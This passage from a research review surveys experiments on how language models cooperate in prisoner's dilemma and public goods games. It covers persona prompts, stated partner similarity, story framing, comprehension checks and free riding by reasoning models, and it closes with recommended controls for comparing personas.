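In Long and Teplica's figures, the average size of the change across all 36 combinations of model and pairing fell from 1.8 points to 0.4, and 14 changes reversed direction. This is a much weaker result than their conclusion that the changes persisted and were only slightly less pronounced. The increase under the selfish goal disappeared, as it would if the first experiment had left out the selfish sentence. The decrease under the collective goal remained in GPT-4o and Claude, at less than 1 point. Three features of the experiment changed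 together, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most.

In a third experiment, four copies of one model, all with the same goal, played 50 games with each prompt, so the prompt that named the other players as copies was accurate. The multiplier was still 1.6, so each contributed point returned 0.4 to the contributor, and the net loss per point tripled from 0.2 to 0.6. With the collective goal, Claude contributed up to 2.5 points more when told the others were copies, Llama contributed up to 1.5 more, and Qwen contributed more for the first five rounds. GPT-4o showed no significant change. With the selfish goal, Qwen contributed more, Llama contributed less and Claude did not change. In the two-player games, the same information had lowered Claude's contributions under the collective goal.

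### Telling a model how similar its partner is

A shared name only vaguely suggests that two players will reason alike. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) instead stated the similarity as a percentage. They told nine models to maximise their own points in a single-round prisoner's dilemma and varied the stated similarity of the other agent's decision-making from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, collecting ten answers at each level. Each player scored 2 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited.

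Suppose a player reads the figure as the probability *s* that the partner will make the same choice, and expects the partner to defect otherwise. Cooperating then earns 2*s* points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating earns more when *s* is above one half. This reasoning is controversial because the player's choice does not cause the partner's. A player who thinks neither choice affects the other will defect at any level of similarity.

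With no mention of similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. The exception was GPT-4o, which chose almost at random. Once the prompt gave a figure, the models separated:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. They reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent.
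- GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every level.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity but never at 100 per cent. In one answer at that level, it reasoned that two identical players would both see that defection is dominant.

All nine models had the same goal and the same information about their partner, but their cooperation rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent when the prompt gave the similarity as 100 per cent. The goal sentence made most of them play alike only when the prompt did not mention similarity.

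Adding a third player weakened the effect. When Kundu and colleagues tested five of the models in a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, only Gemini 3 Flash still cooperated at high rates. DeepSeek and Gemma never exceeded 42 per cent, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. The break-even point, by the same calculation, is again one half, so the payoffs do not explain the drop.

Wording also affected cooperation. When the prompt described the same figures as differences instead of similarities, Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero, while Gemini and GPT barely changed. Gemini and Claude also responded to similarity scores described as coming from random die rolls. Some models respond more to how a partner is described than to whether the description is informative.

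### Personas in groups of three

In the 2025 public goods experiment by Huynh and colleagues, three copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o or Mistral Large played ten rounds with the labels "cooperative" and "selfish". A player who contributed 10 units got back 3.7, 6.7 or 9.7 of them at multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, and so lost 6.3, 3.3 or 0.3 units. All three models contributed more when this loss was smaller.

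The three models almost never contributed under the selfish label. Claude had the highest rate, at 2 per cent, which Huynh and colleagues interpret as a sign of a cooperative tendency from training that persists to some extent despite the prompt. Each model's averages come from only six to ten runs, so the gap between Claude and the others amounts to a few decisions.

Results varied more under the cooperative label. GPT-4o contributed far more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral contributed almost equally in both. The gap between the two languages reached 29 percentage points. The period in which some copies kept contributing while others defected was longest for Claude and shortest for Mistral.

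Every prompt also gave the agents the goal of maximising their personal payoff. A "cooperative" agent therefore had conflicting instructions, which may be why contributions declined even under that label. The label might have a larger effect without the payoff goal.

Huynh and colleagues also had pairs of these models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with neutrally named options and penalties multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, and Mistral defected more as they grew. Pairs of cooperative Mistral agents mostly defected in Vietnamese, although language made almost no difference to Mistral in the public goods game.

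They trained a classifier on artificial game records of four strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift) and applied it to games played by four models. The most common strategy was win-stay-lose-shift for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5 per cent) and GPT-4o (34.1 per cent), always cooperate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7 per cent) and tit-for-tat for Mistral Large (29.9 per cent). These results are weak evidence that the models have distinct strategies, because three of the four strategies look identical when nobody defects, and the percentages exclude records that the classifier labelled with less than 90 per cent confidence. The paper also contradicts itself, since its conclusion says that Llama often defaults to always defect.

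### Size, family and prompting strategy

A much larger comparison shows how much of the variation in group games belongs to the model at all. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, in six group games. Usually two groups of five copies played for five rounds. For each game, Kumar and colleagues placed the models' behaviour on a scale from 0, the best outcome for everyone, to 1, the outcome when players pursue only their own interest. They then estimated how far each factor moved it:

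| Factor | Effect on distance from the group optimum |
|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | −0.058 |
| Asking the model to reason about other players' thinking | −0.035 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | +0.003 (no clear effect) |
| Variant trained to reason at length | +0.021 (no clear effect) |
| Standard deviation between model families | 0.084 |
| Gap between the easiest and hardest games | 0.523 |

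The game matters far more than model size, which Kumar and colleagues call the dominant predictor. A one-standard-deviation difference between model families also has a larger effect than a tenfold difference in size. All the factors together explain 48 per cent of the variation. Asking a model to consider the other players' thinking helped about as much as a fourfold increase in size.

Google's Gemma 4 was the only family clearly different from the average, and it was 0.138 closer to the optimum. Gemma 3, from the same lab, was almost exactly average. As in Affonso's games, a model's version predicts its play better than its lab does.

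Small models were sometimes further from the optimum because they contributed too much. In a game where ten players together needed 100 tokens over ten rounds, an equal share was 1 token per round. Several small models contributed around 9 per round, while larger ones such as Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 contributed between 1 and 2. The small models seemed to choose extreme values regardless of the game, so a high contribution does not always indicate a cooperative strategy.

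Kumar and colleagues also found that rewording the prompt had no credible effect, which seems to conflict with Long and Teplica's results. But Kumar and colleagues averaged over 41 models, so opposite changes in individual models would cancel out. None of their prompts assigned a goal, so their results do not show how much a goal matters compared with the choice of model.

### Whether the goal outweighs the model

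Whether an assigned goal affects cooperation more than the choice of model depends on the goal. In the three-player game, a selfish label outweighed the choice of model and contributions nearly vanished, but a cooperative label did not outweigh it. Part of this difference arises because contributions cannot fall below zero, which leaves little room for models to differ when they all give almost nothing. A selfish goal also does not make models behave alike in every group game. Willis and colleagues had models write programs in advance to play public goods games. Gemini's selfish programs still kept groups well off, while GPT's left them almost as badly off as constant defection would.

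A selfish goal has less influence when the best move is not obvious. In the 2026 catastrophe game by Huynh and colleagues, the group does best if everyone contributes nothing when the risk of catastrophe is below one half, and 20 units each when it is higher. When told that only their own payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing its full share at high risk. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 did not make this change with the same goal.

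Models with the same goal also differ in how their contributions change over a game. In Long and Teplica's reworded games, GPT-4o's contributions held steady or rose over the 20 rounds when it had the collective goal or no goal, regardless of how Claude played. Llama tended to start defecting well before the end. But in the three-player game, GPT-4o's contributions declined like the other models', perhaps because it was prompted to maximise its own payoff.

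Last-round defection depended even less on the goal. In the reworded games, Llama contributed nothing in the last round under all three prompts, including the collective one, but Qwen did not defect in this way. Qwen had also defected in the last round with the original wording, so this behavior can change with the prompt even when the goal stays the same.

One such player can make a group miss its target. If all six players in the catastrophe game contribute 2 units a round, they reach the target of 120 exactly and each keep 20 of their 40 units. A player who skips the last round saves 2 units but leaves the pool at 118. With a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe, that player's expected payoff falls from 20 units to 2.2, and everyone else's falls to 2. In mixed groups, Huynh and colleagues found that a single model of this kind often made the group fail unless its partners had contributed more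 than their share.

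## How story, comprehension and reasoning change the comparison

A difference in cooperation between two models can come partly from the test. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) added a story with moral stakes to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 8 to 50 per cent and o3-mini's fell from 33 to 16, so the story reversed which of these two OpenAI models looked more cooperative. A comparison can also mislead if one model misreads the rules, or if only one of them reasons at length before answering.

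### Four games in five settings

In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, Lorè and Heydari (2024) examined how much GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 responded to the payoffs and how much to the social setting. The models are now several generations old, but the design is still useful. The four games each lasted one round and used the same four payoffs in different arrangements. The table shows the points received by the player making the choice.

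| Game | Both cooperate | Only the player cooperates | Only the player defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Prisoner's delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating always earns more in the prisoner's delight, while the better move in snowdrift and the stag hunt depends on what the partner does. The five settings were a summit between two countries, a meeting of two chief executives, talks on environmental rules, a conversation between colleagues competing for promotion, and a chat between friends. Each model answered 300 times for every combination of game and setting.

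GPT-3.5 mostly defected in all four games, and the setting influenced its answers more than the payoffs did. GPT-4 usually cooperated in the stag hunt and the prisoner's delight and defected in the other two games, but when the players were friends it cooperated in all four. Llama 2 responded to both payoffs and setting, and it distinguished the four games more finely than GPT-4 did.

The setting mattered more than the game for GPT-3.5, but neither mattered much. In the preprint *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), Lorè and Heydari measured how much each game and setting contributed to predicting a model's answers. The contributions add up to about 0.05 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for Llama 2 and 0.88 for GPT-4, where a total of 1 would mean that game and setting together predicted every answer.

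Outside the friends setting, GPT-4 tended to choose whichever option could earn 10 points. A player who only looked for the largest number would do the same, and so would one who expected the partner to choose by coin toss. GPT-4's choices therefore do not show that it had analysed the games. When Lorè and Heydari asked it for explanations, it tended to mistake the other games for the prisoner's dilemma.

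### A setting as an unstated role

The settings were effectively persona prompts. As a chief executive, the model had the "ultimate goal" of making the largest profit for the firm, while as a friend it was to choose what was best for the friendship and fitted its personal values. GPT-4 may have cooperated between friends because the prompt gave it a cooperative goal. Lorè and Heydari also labelled the options C and D, the usual textbook letters for cooperating and defecting.

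A setting can assign a role even when it includes no goal. If a model is told only that it runs a company and its partner runs a rival one, it has to infer what such a person wants. Models from two labs may infer different goals. A label such as "You are cooperative" then modifies a different role in each model, and the experimenter may mistake the resulting difference in behavior for a difference in how the models respond to the label. The interrogation story used by Han and colleagues may have changed what "cooperative" meant in this way.

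Backmann and colleagues gave their models no explicit goals. In one story, the model plays John, who has signed a contract to report his earnings truthfully to a business partner. In another, John runs an AI company that can train on private data, and in a third he can sell a cleaning product that harms the environment. A neutral version had no moral context. The partner either always cooperated or always defected, and in half the conditions a low payoff could bankrupt the model's company and end the game.

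The table gives average cooperation as a percentage, calculated from the results for each condition. The public goods figures show how much of its money a model contributed.

| Model | Dilemma, neutral | Dilemma, moral | Public goods, neutral | Public goods, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 34 | 57 | 32 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 50 | 32 | 86 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 | 38 | 47 | 74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 24 | 24 | 73 |
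| o3-mini | 33 | 16 | 7 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9 | 13 | 3 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 5 | 34 | 55 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 |

Backmann and colleagues report that moral stakes made all nine models more cooperative. This is true when the two games are combined, but in the prisoner's dilemma alone, o3-mini cooperated less and DeepSeek R1 did not change. The gap between the most and least cooperative models also grew, from 34 to 56 points. GPT-4o ranked sixth of nine in the neutral version and second in the moral stories.

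The fall in o3-mini's cooperation was measured over only five games per condition. In the neutral version, o3-mini cooperated in every round of six of its ten games against an opponent that always cooperated, and in no round of the other four. It did not simply ignore ethics, since it contributed far more in the public goods game when the story had moral stakes. Backmann and colleagues suggest that spelling out the harmful option, as the prisoner's dilemma prompts did, may make that option seem legitimate.

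Three paraphrases of two prompts changed the cooperation of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 by only 1.8 points on average. With the original wording, both models already cooperated 100 per cent of the time on one prompt, and R1 cooperated 2 per cent of the time on the other. Only GPT-4o's rate on the second prompt, 75 per cent, could have moved far in either direction, so this is weak evidence that wording does not matter.

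### What comprehension questions can rule out

A model might also defect because it has misread the payoffs or lost track of the game. To test for this, Fontana and colleagues asked Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 about the rules, such as the payoff for a given pair of moves, and about the history, such as which move a player had made in round 5 or the totals so far. They repeated the questions in every round of three 100-round games against a random player. The models answered most types of question correctly 80 to 100 per cent of the time.

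The comprehension questions showed that Llama 2 often made mistakes when an earlier prompt left it to count moves and add up points itself. When Fontana and colleagues put the totals in the prompt, its accuracy on those questions became almost perfect.

The amount of history in the prompt also affected how Llama 2 played. Against a partner who always defected, Llama 2 began to defect consistently after five to ten rounds. With the whole history in the prompt, the model later drifted back towards cooperation and cooperated fully after round 50. With only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. An experimenter who used the full history might have called Llama 2 exceptionally forgiving, when part of the cause was probably its difficulty with long prompts. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played the same way with either amount of history.

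Correct answers to comprehension questions rule out the simplest misunderstandings, but they do not show that a model uses the facts when it chooses. In an example from Lorè and Heydari, GPT-3.5 listed all four payoffs of the prisoner's delight correctly, so it would have passed a question about them. It then recommended defecting because 2 points were "higher than the 3 points" from cooperating.

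An easier game can reveal this kind of failure. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* paired the prisoner's dilemma with a harmony game, which has the same structure as the prisoner's delight. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o did not fully pass this test, but Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost every time in the harmony game. A model that cooperates in every game would also pass, so the test is informative only alongside a game where a player can gain by defecting.

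Fontana and colleagues criticize earlier game studies for generally assuming that models understood the rules. Some persona studies offer indirect evidence of understanding. For example, Claude and GPT-4o switched to defecting when Pal and colleagues described a single-round game. Asking the model directly about the rules would be most useful for explaining Qwen's reversed response to its labels in Han and colleagues' experiments, because the answers could show whether Qwen had misread the penalties. The experimenter should ask with the persona in place, since a persona might change the answers.

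### Reasoning models in a public goods game

Reasoning models produce a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that such models often free-ride on others' contributions.

Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. Each copy then decided how much to contribute to its group's pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the members. With all seven in one group, a contributor got back 0.23 tokens for each token it gave. The prompts stated no goal. Free riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

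| Model | Type | Average contribution | Free riding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | standard | 18.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | standard | 14.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | standard | 14.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | standard | 13.7 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | reasoning | 12.6 | 30 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | reasoning | 11.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | reasoning | 9.3 | 7 |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 9.2 | 51 |
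| o1-mini | reasoning | 5.4 | 69 |

People in an earlier experiment with similar rules contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Every standard model contributed more than every reasoning model, but only o1-mini's contributions steadily collapsed. At low and medium effort, o3-mini settled on a fixed contribution of about 10 tokens, while o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini, each tested in only one run, swung between contributing and defecting.

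Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested their results by varying the multiplier, the punishments and the number of tokens, and by rewriting the prompt as a story about a community project. With 20 tokens per round, Llama's average contribution stayed between 18.5 and 18.8 when the multiplier or punishments changed, while o1-mini's ranged from 1.4 to 6.1. The community story reduced o1-mini's free riding from 69 to 46 per cent. The gap between these two models is therefore robust, although each variation was run only once. But the two models were the extremes of the table, so the checks are weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

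All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, whereas two of the four standard models came from Meta and DeepSeek. Llama and o1-mini therefore differ both in lab and in whether they are reasoning models. Of the 13.3-token gap between them, 3.8 tokens are the gap between Llama and GPT-4o Mini, a standard OpenAI model. The other 9.5 are the gap between GPT-4o Mini and o1-mini, which also differ in more than reasoning. The only comparison within a single model is between o3-mini's effort settings, where contributions rose with more reasoning.

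Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the reasons the models gave. Arguments for free riding appeared in 28 per cent of o1-mini's contribution decisions and in 0.1 per cent of the standard models' decisions. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that agents' private notes contained explicit decisions to withhold help, in a task where they lost nothing by helping. But a stated reason may not be the real cause of a choice. Perrault and Wilder found that when a fact about a partner changed a model's choices, the model's reasoning text did not always mention it. They therefore recommend inferring motives from choices as well as from the text.

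### Later tests of reasoning

Later results do not support a general rule that reasoning makes models defect. In Affonso's games, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time and its thinking version 26.5 per cent. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated more than its standard model, V3. Backmann and colleagues found that R1 cooperated less than V3, but their prompts asked every model to think step by step, so V3 also reasoned in writing.

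*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* compared older standard models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with newer reasoning models from the same labs. The newer models cooperated slightly more with partners who had a good reputation (61.9 per cent against 58.5) and clearly more with those who had a bad one (41.5 per cent against 33.4). However, the two generations also differ in training data, size and safety training.

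*The Memory Curse* (2026) isolates the effect of written reasoning better, because it tested the same models with and without it. Reasoning lowered Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation by 93.1 points in a trust game, in which one player hands over money and relies on the other to return some. That figure is a worst case, taken from the game in which reasoning reduced the model's cooperation most. In simpler games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the more capable models often cooperated 100 per cent of the time either way. The effect of reasoning depends on the game and the model, and it can be hidden when models already cooperate fully.

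### Fixed and changing partners

A repeated game should also give a model a reason to treat a lasting partner differently from a stranger. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* tested this with five small open models over 100 rounds. In the human data, people cooperated about twice as often with a fixed partner as with changing ones. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Falcon stayed above 87 per cent in both. Gemma's cooperation fell from 93 to 88 per cent when partners changed, the largest drop of any model. Llama 3.1 and Phi Mini cooperated more when partners changed, with Phi Mini rising from 28 to 50 per cent.

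These models did not show the human response to repetition, but the experiment cannot establish why. Each condition was apparently run only once. When partners changed, the prompt also left out the history with a particular opponent, and the opponent was an agent without memory. The fixed-partner prompt included "you are a human decision-maker", which is itself a persona. As in the prompts by Pal and colleagues, the cooperative option always had the same name and position, which might explain Qwen's perfect record.

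*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* similarly found that its models did not distinguish single encounters from repeated ones with fixed neighbours. The models often settled into a two-round cycle that depended more on their own previous moves than on their neighbours'. Other models do respond to the prospect of future rounds, including Gemini 2.5 Flash in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments and GPT-5 in the experiments by Pal and colleagues. If a model does not respond to repetition, a persona may change how often it cooperates without changing any strategy for dealing with a partner.

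### Controls for a persona comparison

Some ways of playing do survive changes to the test. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, report that their models' behavioural signatures were stable across robustness checks. A persona study can find out whether its own results are equally stable by building the checks into the design:

- Give the options neutral names, and vary both the names and their order between games.
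- Write several versions of each persona and report the differences between them. Rewording removed most of the apparent effect of a named partner in Long and Teplica's experiments. Include personas that leave cooperation well away from 0 and 100 per cent, where wording has room to matter.
- Ask about the rules, the goal and the history while the persona is in the prompt, and add a game in which cooperating is always best.
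- Run each model with reasoning on and off where the lab allows it, and compare like with like. A request to explain each move counts as part of the reasoning setting, because it can change the move.
- Have every model play the same fixed opponents, including some that defect and then return to cooperation.

Five models, three prompts (cooperative, selfish and neutral), five wordings, two reasoning settings and five opponents make 750 combinations. Ten games of each would be 7,500 games, fewer than the 10,000 that Han and colleagues ran.
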